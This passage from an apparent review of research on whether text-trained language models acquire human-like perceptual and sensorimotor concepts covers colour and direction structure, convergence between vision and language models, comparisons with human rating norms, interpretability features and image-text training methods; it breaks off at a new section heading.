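Even if a model trained on text uses "red" to refer to red, it might treat red as more like green than like orange. How likely that is depends on how much of what people see gets into what they write. People choose words partly because of how things look, so the words that appear near "red" contain some information about the colour.

Here is a made-up example. Each number is how often a colour word occurs near another word in a small collection of text.

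| | blood | flame | lemon |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| orange | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| yellow | 0 | 3 | 4 |

A program can compare two colour words by calculating the cosine similarity of their rows. For red and orange, it multiplies the two numbers in each column and adds the products, which gives 4 × 0 + 3 × 5 + 0 × 0 = 15. It then divides by the lengths of both rows. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is 5 for every row here, so the result is 15/25 = 0.6. Cosine similarity is 1 if two words have the same neighbours in the same proportions and 0 if they have none in common. Orange and yellow also score 0.6, but red and yellow score only 9/25 = 0.36. These scores place orange between red and yellow, as in a rainbow, although the program has only counted words.

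Some words that appear near a colour word have little to do with how the colour looks. If the text also mentions the Red Army five times, this adds a column in which red has 5 and the other colours have 0. Red's similarity to orange then falls from 0.6 to about 0.42, though the colours look the same.

Language models learn from the same patterns without keeping a table like this, and they can also use word order and whole sentences. The patterns aren't limited to colour. In *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, Gatti et al. (2022) cite evidence that researchers can recover some properties of geographical maps by analysing which words occur together.

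### Colours and directions

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared how language models arrange colour words with how colours look to people. The researchers used 330 colour chips that 51 English speakers had named. Each chip has a position in a colour space called CIELAB, where the distance between two colours roughly corresponds to how different they look. The position of "red", for example, was the average position of the chips that people had called red. The researchers took the 18 most common colour words, which make 153 pairs, and tested whether pairs that were more alike in the models were also closer together in the colour space. They put every colour word into the same set of simple sentences, so that differences between sentences could not affect the result.

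| Source of the word vectors | Agreement on distances | Score for predicting a chip's colour |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of words within three places, adjusted for how common they are | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| BERT, best layer | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA, best layer | 0.23 | 0.78 |

The first column of numbers is Kendall's rank correlation. A score of 0.24 means that BERT and the colour space agree about 62% of the time on which of two pairs of colours is more alike, where chance would give 50%. All four scores are unlikely to be due to luck, and the agreement disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. So text contains some information about how colours look. But the agreement is modest, and BERT, a text-trained model from 2018, scored barely higher on this measure than the much simpler fastText.

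For the last column, Abdou and colleagues trained a linear map, a formula that multiplies and adds the numbers in a vector, to predict a chip's position in the colour space. They then subtracted the score the same method got with shuffled positions. The results look much better, but they are harder to interpret. A chip has no vector in a language model, so they gave each chip a weighted average of the vectors for all the words people had used to name it. Two similar chips, each called "blue" by most people and "teal" by a few, would get nearly the same average whatever vectors the model had for those words. Some of the success may therefore come from how people named the chips, which would help explain why simple word counts did almost as well as BERT.

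The differences between colours fit the idea that text carries traces of perception. Colour words that describe many different things matched the colour space better than those that mostly occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death". Warm colours also matched better than cool ones. Earlier research found that people communicate more efficiently about warm colours, perhaps because the objects they care about are more often warm-coloured and backgrounds more often cool. Abdou and colleagues suggest that text reflects this bias.

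A match between the arrangement of a model's concepts and that of the perceived world is more useful if the model can apply it. The octopus that had learned how four objects stood around a table still needed someone to point to two of them before it could identify all four. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a few identified examples would likewise be enough for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and four smaller GPT-2 models.

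The worlds were small grids of zeros containing a single 1. A prompt might show grids labelled "north", "east" and "northeast" according to where the 1 was, followed by an unlabelled grid with the 1 at the bottom. The correct answer was "south", which none of the examples had used. For colours, the prompt paired names with codes for the amounts of red, green and blue, so that (255, 0, 0) was "red". It included 63 colours, most from one region such as the reds, and the test colours came from other regions.

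A model could have memorised web pages in which "north" goes with the top of a grid. The researchers therefore also rotated the worlds. In one rotation, every grid with the 1 at the top had the label "east" and every grid with the 1 on the right had the label "south". This made the labels wrong but kept opposite directions opposite. In a third version, they assigned the labels at random, which destroyed those relations. The table gives the percentage of GPT-3's first answers that were correct.

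| Words | True world | Rotated worlds | Random world | Guessing among the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial terms, such as "left" and "top" (6) | 28 | 27 | 13 | 16 |
| Compass directions (8) | 30 | 29 | 8 | 13 |
| Colours (367) | 23 | 21 | 11 | Under 1 |

The paper's text gives over 40% for colours, but its table gives 23%. Rotation made almost no difference, while random labels cut GPT-3's accuracy by roughly half or more. This is good evidence that GPT-3 was using relations it had learned between the words, not just memorized pairings of words and positions. The smaller models did no better than chance on directions.

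GPT-3 was still wrong about 70% of the time, though its wrong answers for colours were closer to the right ones than random colour names were. The scoring was also generous, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red", which may be why GPT-3 got 11% even in the random world. A more basic limitation is that the grids and colour codes were themselves text. Patel and Pavlick showed that a model can map words onto an arrangement of digits, but acknowledge that real visual input would be much harder to put into this form.

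### Concepts from descriptions

Directions and colours are small sets of words with a tidy structure. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead studied 1,854 everyday objects. (This is not the team mentioned earlier that used the Glasgow and Lancaster Norms.) They gave LLaMA3-70B, a text-trained model, a few descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the right word, and then a new description followed only by an arrow. For example, "Earth's natural satellite" should lead to "moon". They took the model's internal state at the final arrow as its representation of the concept. Because this representation comes from a description instead of the word itself, it avoids the ambiguity of words like "bat", which can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment.

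The model gave the right word 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24. The researchers also tested it with a misleading example that paired the test description with a false label, such as a random string of letters. When this was the only example, the model copied the false label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word, so it was not just copying the word that had followed the description before.

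They then compared the model's representations with several kinds of human judgement:

| What people did | How well the model's representations predicted it |
|---|---|
| Rated how similar the concepts in 999 pairs were | Rank correlation of 0.78, against 0.46 for fastText |
| Picked the odd one out of three pictured objects | 52.4% of choices, against 43.5% for fastText |
| Sorted 962 objects into 23 categories, such as animals and food | 90.6% of objects in the right category |
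| Rated things on features, such as animals on speed | Median rank correlation of 0.82 over 52 combinations of category and feature |

The odd-one-out result is the most informative about perception, because people were looking at pictures. A random guess would be right a third of the time, and even a perfect predictor would be right only about 67.7% of the time, because people disagree. The model scored a little over halfway between those two figures. It did worst when people seemed to have chosen by colour or texture.

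This is compatible with the finding that models learn something about how colours are arranged, because knowing that orange is between red and yellow is different from knowing which objects are orange. Text seems to contain more information about how colours relate to each other than about which objects have them. People often don't mention a thing's usual colour, as Ostarek and colleagues found with animals. Blind people also differed most from sighted people when sorting animals by colour, a parallel that Xu, Zhang and colleagues draw.

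The brain comparison used scans of three people who had looked at 8,740 photographs of 720 kinds of object. For each tiny region of the brain, the researchers fitted a formula that predicted its activity from the model's representations, then tested the formula on objects they had left out. The predictions succeeded in many areas, especially those that respond to objects, faces, bodies and places, and to some extent in the areas that first process signals from the eyes. In those early areas, however, a representation built from people's own odd-one-out choices explained activity that the language model's representations did not. Like the behavioural results, this suggests that the model lacks some visual detail.

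### Asking a model to imagine seeing

A language model may have information about appearance that doesn't show when it only reads a caption. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) tested whether a short instruction could bring it out. They used Qwen3 language models, trained only on text, and DINOv2, a vision network trained only on images. Their main test used 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images.

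The agreement score compared each caption's neighbours with those of its matching image. The caption's neighbours were the ten other captions closest to it in the language model, and the image's were the ten other images closest to it in DINOv2. If four of those captions matched four of those images, the pair scored 0.4. The overall score was the average for all pairs.

The score rose when the researchers let the model continue each caption for 128 tokens and averaged its internal states over the continuation. It rose further when the prompt asked the model to imagine seeing what the caption described. Asking it to imagine hearing the scene lowered the score with DINOv2. In a similar test with captions of sounds, asking the model to imagine hearing raised its agreement with an audio network, while asking it to imagine seeing lowered it. None of these effects appeared when the model read the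 prompt and caption without writing anything.

One caption described nasi goreng Pattaya, fried rice wrapped in an omelette. Without a cue, the model wrote about where people eat the dish, and the captions it represented most similarly included ones for a Thai dish, a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the cue to see, it wrote about the rice, the omelette and the toppings, and the most similar captions included ones for filled pancakes and spaghetti with pulled pork, which a vision network also represents as more similar to the dish. The cue didn't always help. For a map of a crater on Mars called Suess, the model wrote about Narnia and Dr. Seuss.

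Two further tests checked whether visual vocabulary alone could explain the effect. Agreement fell when the researchers rewrote the model's continuations without words for sights and sounds. But adding ten random visual words to each caption also lowered agreement, so the details had to suit the scene. In a more practical test, Qwen3-14B answered 2,334 yes-or-no questions about pictures using only captions. The cue to imagine seeing raised its score from 64.8 to 67.1.

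The paper's title claims too much if "perceive" means seeing. The model had no image, and the cue made it write about how things usually look. A person could do the same for a dish she had only read about. But the experiment shows that a text-trained model can have more information about appearance than its first reaction to a caption suggests, so any study that measures only that reaction calls for caution.

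### Do networks converge on one structure?

Isola and Cheung had earlier proposed, with Minyoung Huh and Tongzhou Wang, a broader explanation of why language and vision models agree. Their Platonic representation hypothesis (2024) is named after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. A photograph of a cup and a sentence about it are like two shadows of the same cup. If networks get better at modelling their data by modelling the reality behind it, they should end up with the same structure whether they learn from text, images or sounds. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) adds brain activity as another projection of that reality, which would make the hypothesis a reason to expect human concepts to have this structure too.

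Huh and colleagues' main evidence came from neighbour scores on a set of 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions. More capable language models matched vision networks more closely. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with far more images. On the original set, the vision network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA scored 0.135, which means they shared on average between one and two of each item's ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01. When the pool of possible neighbours grew to 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008.

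In a small collection, an item may have the same nearest neighbour in two networks because nothing closer is available. If a collection has only two pictures of cars, for example, each is likely to be the other's nearest neighbour in both networks. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour may be a different car in the same pose in a vision network, but a caption about the same make of car in a language model. But larger collections don't reduce agreement between all networks. Pairs that had both learned from text, or both from images, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. And when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest hundredth of the collection as neighbours, agreement between language and vision networks stayed steady as the collection grew. So the two kinds of network seem to form similar broad groups but arrange the items within them differently.

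Captions leave out much of what a picture shows, so the researchers also tried descriptions of up to 500 words. Agreement between language and vision models improved only until the descriptions reached 100 to 250 words. At that point, they agreed on the overall order of distances only 51% to 58% as well as vision networks agreed with each other. Among 55 language models, recent ones that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer agreed more with the vision model DINOv2, though part of the original trend continued on tests closer to predicting text.

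Other researchers are more optimistic. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* reports that vision and language models share distinctions subtle enough to reflect human judgements. Agreement scores also depend on what counts as chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compares 204 pairs of models and shuffles the matching between images and captions 500 times to find how high a score can get by chance. Fabian Gröger and colleagues had found that such corrections remove most of the evidence that models agree on the overall arrangement, but leave their agreement on near neighbours. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is still a broad group.

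Their results are strong evidence against the claim that text and images lead to the same representation, but weaker evidence against the claim that text can produce concepts like ours. A person can have the concept of a car without any view on which two photographs of cars are most alike. Agreement on broad groups matters more for concepts, and the gap between language and vision is smaller at that level. When the researchers averaged the images in each category and compared the categories, language and vision agreed at 0.79, while the vision networks that agreed least with each other scored 0.94.

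In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) asked whether networks also respond to their representations in similar ways. For each word, they calculated the change to a network's internal state that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then looked for a single rotation that would turn one network's changes into another's, and tested it on words they had not used to find it.

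In one test, researchers took the change from "dog" to "elephant" in a text-trained model, rotated it and added it to the internal states of Qwen3-VL, a multimodal model, while it processed a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL answered "elephant" when asked what was in the picture. In another test, the image showed two dogs side by side and the researchers applied the change to only one half. The model reported the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests like this one.

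Qwen3-VL had learned from images together with text, so its training may have created this match. The researchers therefore tried 19 image classifiers that had never received text. The rotated changes still pushed every classifier towards the right category, but only about a fifth as strongly as the classifier's own changes did, and about two thirds of the effect also spread to closely related categories. But these classifiers had still learned from a list of 1,000 categories chosen by people. Vision networks trained without such a list did not match the language models on this measure. Murphy and Brostow conclude that the match requires a network trained to produce words or categories. If so, some of the common structure may come from how people divide up the world, not just from the world.

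### Finding structure that a model does not use

Most of these studies look for human-like structure inside a model, but the information they find may play no part in what the model does. An expert might be able to tell from a letter's handwriting that its author was left-handed, even though this has no effect on what the letter means. Likewise, a linear map might recover colours from a model's vectors even if the model never uses that part of them when it writes about colours. Training the map adds a further difficulty, because it selects and weights whichever numbers work best. The brain comparison has the same limitation, since the researchers fitted a separate formula to each region. It shows that the model's vectors contain information related to brain activity, not that the brain and the model process it in the same way. Xu, Zhang and colleagues accept that language models "do not necessarily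 draw on these representations" when producing ordinary text.

Comparing distances or neighbours avoids training a map, but it doesn't show that a model uses the distances either. Tests of behaviour give better evidence of use. To name the held-out directions in a rotated world, GPT-3 must have used some information about how directions are related, although its answers don't show where in the network that information is.

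Changing the internal state, as Murphy and Brostow did, gives more direct evidence because the answer changes with it. But a network can respond to changes that would never occur in normal operation. Pressing on a closed eye can make a person see a patch of light, even though people don't normally see by means of pressure. To find out whether a model relies on a representation, researchers would also need to remove it and check whether the model does worse on tasks that should depend on it.

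## Where do language models' concepts differ from human ones?

Researchers can also learn what information a model uses by asking the model and people the same questions and comparing their answers. A flower, for example, is pleasant, small, soft and fragrant, and people pick it with their hands. A model might agree with people about some of these qualities and disagree about others.

### Emotions, senses and movements

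Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with those of four models from 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. They divided 18 qualities into three domains. Seven qualities are non-sensorimotor, such as pleasantness, size and whether people associate a word with men or women, and these come from the Glasgow Norms. The six sensory and five motor qualities come from the Lancaster Norms.

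GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93 for both pleasantness and concreteness, but at 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm. The correlation for excitement was only 0.64, so the correlations for the different domains overlap somewhat.

For each quality, Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. The table counts the qualities for which they found no clear evidence that it did.

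| Domain | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor (7 qualities) | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory (6 qualities) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor (5 qualities) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 20 |

All six successes in the sensory and motor domains came from GPT-4. For touch, sight, and hand and arm actions, it matched individual people more closely than they matched each other.

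A model can agree with people as well as they agree with each other and still be well short of their shared view, because individual quirks lower people's agreement with each other. Suppose two people's ratings of touch correlate at 0.36, and they differ only through random quirks. Each person's ratings then correlate at 0.6, the square root of 0.36, with the average of a very large group. If a model's ratings also correlate at 0.6 with that average, and its errors are unrelated to anyone's quirks, its ratings will correlate with each person's at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, the same as two people's ratings do.

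The models' failures are therefore more informative than their successes. Differences in sample size are unlikely to explain these failures. Xu and colleagues had 22,730 pairs of people for each non-sensorimotor quality, but only 105 for each sensory quality and 196 for each motor one. Smaller samples make it harder to detect that a model has fallen short, so they should have made the models look better in the sensory and motor domains.

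Representational similarity, which compares how the words are arranged within a domain, declined less regularly. For the two OpenAI models, the average score was only about 0.02 lower in the sensory domain than in the non-sensorimotor one, but about 0.21 lower in the motor domain. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower in both the sensory and motor domains. The Google result is less reliable because PaLM failed to return many of the ratings, and its sensory ratings covered only 2,474 words.

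Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the models' difficulty with movement. Text may seldom describe it. For example, someone might write "she opened the door" without mentioning her hand. Or people may need to move to learn which actions go with a concept. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The instructions may also have contributed, because people who rated body parts saw a picture of them, while the models read a description. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), which tested other models on the same norms, left out the body-part ratings for this reason.

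### Did images make GPT-4 more human-like?

If learning from images made GPT-4 and Gemini more human-like than their text-only predecessors, they should have improved most on qualities closely connected with sight. Xu and colleagues measured this connection by correlating people's ratings of each quality with their ratings of visual experience. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy a thing is to imagine, 0.62 for concreteness, and only 0.01 for taste.

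How strongly a quality is connected with sight accounted for about 70% of the variation across qualities in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and about 26% of the variation in how much Gemini improved on PaLM.

However, the newer models also differ from the older ones in other ways, and better learning from text could produce some of the same pattern. The correlation with human ratings of concreteness rose from 0.71 for GPT-3.5 to 0.93 for GPT-4. Concreteness is connected with sight, since concrete things are usually visible, but a model doesn't need pictures to learn that "hammer" is more concrete than "justice". On taste, GPT-3.5's ratings matched individual people's far less closely than people's ratings matched each other, while GPT-4's matched them about as closely as people's did. Photographs of food are unlikely to explain much of that improvement.

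Xu and colleagues report that a later model, DeepSeek-V3, performed comparably to GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 is generally understood to have learned only from text. If so, images may not have been necessary for GPT-4's improvement. This comparison is suggestive, but experiments that change only the images are needed to test whether they were necessary.

### What comes to mind for "justice"?

A rating question specifies which quality to consider. If someone instead asks a model what comes to mind for "justice", the model has to choose among courts, anger, fairness and a pair of scales.

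In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including leading ones from early 2026, to list four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. In an earlier study, people had done the same with the original German words. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories, which the prompt illustrated with example answers for "sympathy": sensorimotor ("hug"), social ("friends"), internal states and emotions ("joy"), and verbal associations ("sun").

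For each word, they calculated the share of answers in each category, then correlated the models' shares with people's across the words. This tests whether a model gives sensorimotor answers for the same words as people do, rather than just how often it gives them. Suppose sensorimotor answers make up half of people's answers for "art", a quarter for "adventure" and none for "theory". A model with the shares for "art" and "theory" swapped would give sensorimotor answers just as often overall, but its correlation with people would be −1.

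Compared with people, the models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions and internal states. They mentioned sensory and motor properties about as often as people did, but frequently for different words. The table gives the average correlation over the four categories and the results on a rating task for six of the models.

| Model | Listing properties | Rating words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.375 | 0.707 |
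| Qwen3 8B | 0.373 | 0.703 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.301 | 0.717 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.283 | 0.341 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.277 | 0.760 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.256 | 0.719 |
| Estimated human ceiling | 0.974 | 0.89 |

In the rating task, the models rated how strongly they related 751 nouns to 14 qualities, including colour, emotion, morality and time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 0.76. The paper's main text gives the human ceiling as about 0.89, but an appendix gives it as 0.78, which would leave almost no gap. Whichever is right, the models did much better when the question named the quality. Larger models were also better at rating, but size made no consistent difference to listing.

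The results also suggest that text contains more information about the senses than tests of the 2023 models showed. Llama 3.1 70B, a text-trained model, scored 0.73 on the sensory qualities, while the 8B version scored −0.16. Movement was still difficult, though not equally for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.88 on the sensory qualities but 0.12 on the one motor quality, a thing's own motion, while some smaller models did much better on that quality.

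The listing result probably overstates the gap between models and people. The ceiling of 0.97 estimates how well one group of people would match another, and groups match better than individuals do. Each model's score combines ten runs of a single model, which are arguably more like ten lists from one person. Nobody would expect one person's associations to match a group's that closely. But the models also matched each other much better than they matched people, so individual differences can't explain the whole gap.

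The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to sort the answers into categories. It agreed with a human expert on 67% of them, compared with 77% agreement between two people in the German study. When the researchers replaced its classifications with human ones for three of the leading models, the average correlation changed by only about 0.01.

A second experiment used different categories and 236 abstract words from another study. The best model scored 0.36, against a human ceiling of 0.91. The study also included concrete words, on which the models scored between 0.29 and 0.53, against a human ceiling above 0.9. The models therefore fell short on concrete words too, so Chlapanis and colleagues go too far in concluding that the gap is specific to abstract concepts.

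Chlapanis and colleagues' experiments don't isolate the effect of learning without a body or senses. Many of the leading models had also learned from images, although the two best at listing properties, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 8B, were text models. Developers had also tuned the models as assistants, which rewards clear and informative answers. Someone trying to be informative might answer "justice" with "law" and "fairness" even if anger came to mind first. Chlapanis and colleagues attribute the excess of verbal associations to training that predicts text. To test that explanation, they would need to compare the models with their versions from before the tuning.

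### Information that a model has but doesn't mention

A model that seldom mentions emotions might still represent which words are emotional. Chlapanis and colleagues looked for this information in two small Gemma 3 models using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large set. The individual numbers in that state are hard to interpret, but a feature often becomes active for a recognisable topic, such as food or family.

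Their search had three steps:

1. They chose 426 nouns that earlier human ratings had marked as strongly sensorimotor, emotional, social or abstract, and had another model write ten sentences ending in each noun.
2. They removed the noun and recorded which features were active just before the model would have produced it. A feature became a candidate if it was typically active for at least five nouns in one category.
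3. They gave the model the 751 nouns from the rating task, asked it to list properties, and tested whether each candidate was more active for nouns that people had rated higher on a quality.

For most qualities, the best feature's correlation with people's ratings was between 0.6 and 0.8. Some features matched people's ratings better than the model's own ratings did. Picking the best of many features exaggerates such correlations, but probably not by enough to explain these. With 751 words, a feature unrelated to a quality would usually have a correlation within about 0.07 of zero, and even the highest of several thousand such correlations would be unlikely to come near 0.6.

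It is harder to tell what the features represent. One feature that correlated with sensory ratings at 0.58 was active mostly for edible things. Food has a strong taste and smell, so a feature for the topic of food would correlate with sensory ratings even if it contained no information about how food tastes.

To test whether the features affect what a model writes, the researchers steered Gemma 3 4B by fixing one feature at a high value while the model listed properties. Steering a feature for internal states increased properties of that kind by 9.4%, and steering a social feature increased social properties by 14.7%. The sensory and motor features each increased sensorimotor properties by about 5%.

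The effect of steering is evidence that the features influence the model's answers, but it doesn't explain why those answers normally differ from people's. Steering pushes the model towards emotion for every word, whereas people mention emotion much more for some words than for others. Chlapanis and colleagues treat steering only as a check on the features, and accept that it doesn't eliminate the difference.

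### Training a model on human ratings

If a model has information that its ratings don't reflect, a small amount of further training might bring it out. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on the Lancaster ratings of 2,358 English words, a total of 25,938 examples covering all 11 senses and body parts. They then tested it on 1,572 other words.

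The model's representational similarity to people rose from 0.192 to 0.724. The researchers also trained separate versions on Dutch ratings and on multiple-choice questions about perception. The Dutch version reached 0.577 on the English words. Although it was trained only on sensory ratings, its representational similarity for body parts also rose, from 0.105 to 0.345. The version trained on multiple-choice questions improved much less.

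Wu and colleagues conclude that the training reorganised the model's "semantic space", because the words the original model rated most accurately were not the ones the trained model rated most accurately. They argue that if training had improved the ratings of every word by a similar amount, the ranking of words by accuracy would have stayed roughly the same.

But they measured only the models' ratings, and the order could change without any change in the models' concepts. Suppose a model knows which things are more visible than others but rates them all about 4 out of 5. Its ratings will look accurate for words that people also rate 4 and wrong for words that people rate 1. If training teaches the model to use the whole scale, its ratings will improve most for the second group, although it has learned nothing new about how visible things are.

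The improvements carried over from Dutch to English and from senses to body parts, which shows that the model had learned more than a list of answers. But it may have learned only how to use the scale, which would also help in another language or with body parts. The poor result from multiple-choice training fits this explanation, since those questions don't teach how to use the scale. There were only 800 of them, however, so the model may also have had too little training.

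A formula can also learn to predict ratings without changing the model. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) fits one that predicts the 11 Lancaster ratings from existing word vectors, using more than 34,000 words. If it predicts the ratings of new words well, the information it uses must already be in the vectors. The Gemma features that matched people better than the model's own ratings did also suggest that training may partly teach a model to report what it already represents.

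Researchers could test whether the concept has changed by giving the trained model other tasks that use the same knowledge. A model with a better concept of a sponge should not only rate it higher for touch, but also be more likely to infer that it can fit through a narrow gap, or to include softness when listing its properties.

### One concept or several?

People usually draw on the same knowledge whether they are rating, listing or comparing things. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested whether GPT-3 did so too. They used 30 concepts, half of them tools and half reptiles or amphibians, and three tasks:

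- In the first task, participants listed the features of each thing, and others checked which features applied to it.
- In the second, they saw a word such as "cobra" and chose which of two other words was more similar to it.
- In the third, they rated the similarity of every pair on a scale from 1 to 7.

Each task produced a map of the concepts, and the researchers calculated how much of the variation in distances on one map matched the variation on another.

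| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Listing features and choosing the more similar word | 96% | 72% |
| Listing features and rating pairs | 84% | Under 50% |
| Choosing the more similar word and rating pairs | 72% | Under 50% |

The human result is striking because the feature lists came from Dutch-speaking Belgians, while Americans did the other two tasks years later. GPT-3's feature lists matched the Belgians' lists more closely (89%) than they matched its own ratings of pairs. Suresh and colleagues suggest that people have a stable "core" of conceptual knowledge that GPT-3 may lack, because it computes its representation of each word from the surrounding text.

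Both of GPT-3's lowest scores came from its ratings of pairs, which also matched people's ratings poorly. GPT-3 may therefore have had one set of concepts but been bad at using a seven-point scale. The choice of words also makes high agreement easier to achieve, since any two maps that separate tools from reptiles will agree about a great deal. Asking some models to reason step by step made their maps more like people's, but it made only some of those models more consistent across tasks.

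GPT-3 is now mainly of historical interest, and later evidence is mixed. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compared how eight models chose between words with the distances between their internal states. The choices revealed a substantial part of how those states are arranged, so a model's answers can reflect its internal structure. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also found that the LLaMA3-70B representations they examined contained the information for several tasks at once, though this doesn't show that the model uses it consistently.

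The models in the Grounding Gap study could often rate how closely a word was related to emotion, but they did not mention emotion for the same words as people did. Because the two tasks used different sets of words, the study doesn't directly measure whether a model is consistent with itself. People also show different parts of what they know in different tasks. Someone can know that a funeral is sad but answer "black clothes" when asked what comes to mind. But the models' answers differed from people's much more in one task than in the other.

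### Remembered ratings

The Glasgow and Lancaster Norms are available online, so a model's training data may include them. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) warns that if a model has learned the published concreteness ratings for "table" and "freedom", repeating them doesn't show that it could rate a new word. It recommends searching the training text where developers have made it available, and collecting new ratings for new words if the published ratings appear in it.

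Possible memorisation makes high scores harder to interpret than low ones. GPT-3.5 did badly on touch and movement, which it would not have done if it had memorised the Lancaster Norms and used them. But memorisation could exaggerate the difference between domains if ratings of pleasantness and concreteness are more common online than ratings of torso movements. Xu and colleagues checked their results against other sets of human ratings, and the models' scores were mostly similar. Those ratings were also public, so the check mainly tests whether the results depend on one set of questions.

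Memorisation is a more serious concern for the fine-tuning experiment. The 1,572 test words were not in the fine-tuning data, but their ratings were in the published norms, which GPT-4o-mini could have seen during its original training. Fine-tuning on 2,358 other words from the same list might then have taught it to recall those ratings. Its low scores before fine-tuning don't rule this out, because it could have memorised the ratings without using them when asked.

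*Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) avoids much of this difficulty. The researchers collected new ratings and predicted them from static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. They chose these over large language models partly because the embeddings were not trained on images or the ratings. This method can measure what information text contains, but not whether a chatbot uses it.

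### Answers about other people

The second difficulty is that the models and the people were given different questions. The Lancaster instructions are about how strongly "you" experience something through each sense or part of the body. When Xu and colleagues gave the models these instructions, the models generated replies that they had no body and so could not experience anything. The researchers then asked how strongly "human beings" experience it, and changed the Glasgow questions in the same way.

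Xu and colleagues argue that a model must still use its own internal representations to answer. This is true, but those representations could include knowledge about people's experience that plays no part in the model's concept of the thing they experience. Someone who has never tasted coffee may know that people find it bitter. But if she forgot this whenever she guessed who would want sugar, we would doubt that it was part of her working concept of coffee.

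Asking a model about a concept may change what researchers are trying to measure. *Don't Ask* (2026) examined models' ratings of their own emotional states during a conversation. The ratings mostly followed the models' internal states after the question and had little connection with their states before it. The experiment concerned emotion, not concepts of objects, but the same could happen with questions about touch. Asking how a sponge feels may lead a model to work out information it would not have used in an ordinary sentence about washing up.

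Low ratings for sensorimotor qualities are less ambiguous if the model interprets the scale correctly. A model that cannot predict how strongly people experience a sponge through touch seems to lack some information about human experience, regardless of whose experience the question is about.

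## Does training on images bring models' concepts closer to ours?

A photograph of a sponge shows its holes and its colour, which people writing about sponges rarely mention. A model that learns from photographs as well as text might gain information that text lacks. But it might only get better at using information it already had, or learn the same things from fewer examples. Xu, Peng and colleagues compared GPT-4 and Gemini with their predecessors, but the models also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show which of these explanations is right.

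### How engineers join pictures to words

One method trains two networks together, one for pictures and one for text. The best-known example is CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web. The networks turn pictures and captions into vectors of the same length. Training, called contrastive learning, scores every picture in a batch against every caption by multiplying their vectors number by number and adding the products. It then adjusts the networks so that each picture scores higher with its own caption than with the others.

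Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input*, give the formula. If vᵢ is the vector for picture i and uⱼ is the vector for caption j, the loss for picture i is

−log [ exp(vᵢ·uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·uⱼ/τ) ]

where τ controls how much a difference in scores matters. Training also does the same calculation from captions to pictures and tries to make the average loss small.

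Suppose a batch contains only two pictures, one of a cup and one of a dog, with their captions. Before training, the picture of the cup might score 0 with both captions. The fraction in brackets is then 1/2, and the loss is about 0.69. If training raises the score with the right caption to 2 (after dividing by τ) and leaves the other at 0, the fraction rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

The other method starts with a language model that is already trained. An image network divides a picture into patches and produces a vector for each patch. A small connecting network usually converts these vectors into a form that the language model can process like words at the start of a text. The language model then learns to predict the words that follow, such as the answer to a question about the picture. LLaVA, an open model that researchers often study, works this way.

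Contrastive learning forces pictures and words into a shared space, because the loss depends on comparing their vectors directly. Reversing the sign of every number in the picture vectors, but not the caption vectors, would turn the best matches into the worst. Predicting the next word doesn't require a shared space, because a language model can learn to produce "cup" from a picture's vectors even if they are far from its vector for "cup". Many systems combine the two methods. LLaVA, for example, learns to predict words from the output of CLIP's image network, which had already learned to match pictures with text.

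### Learning words from one child's video

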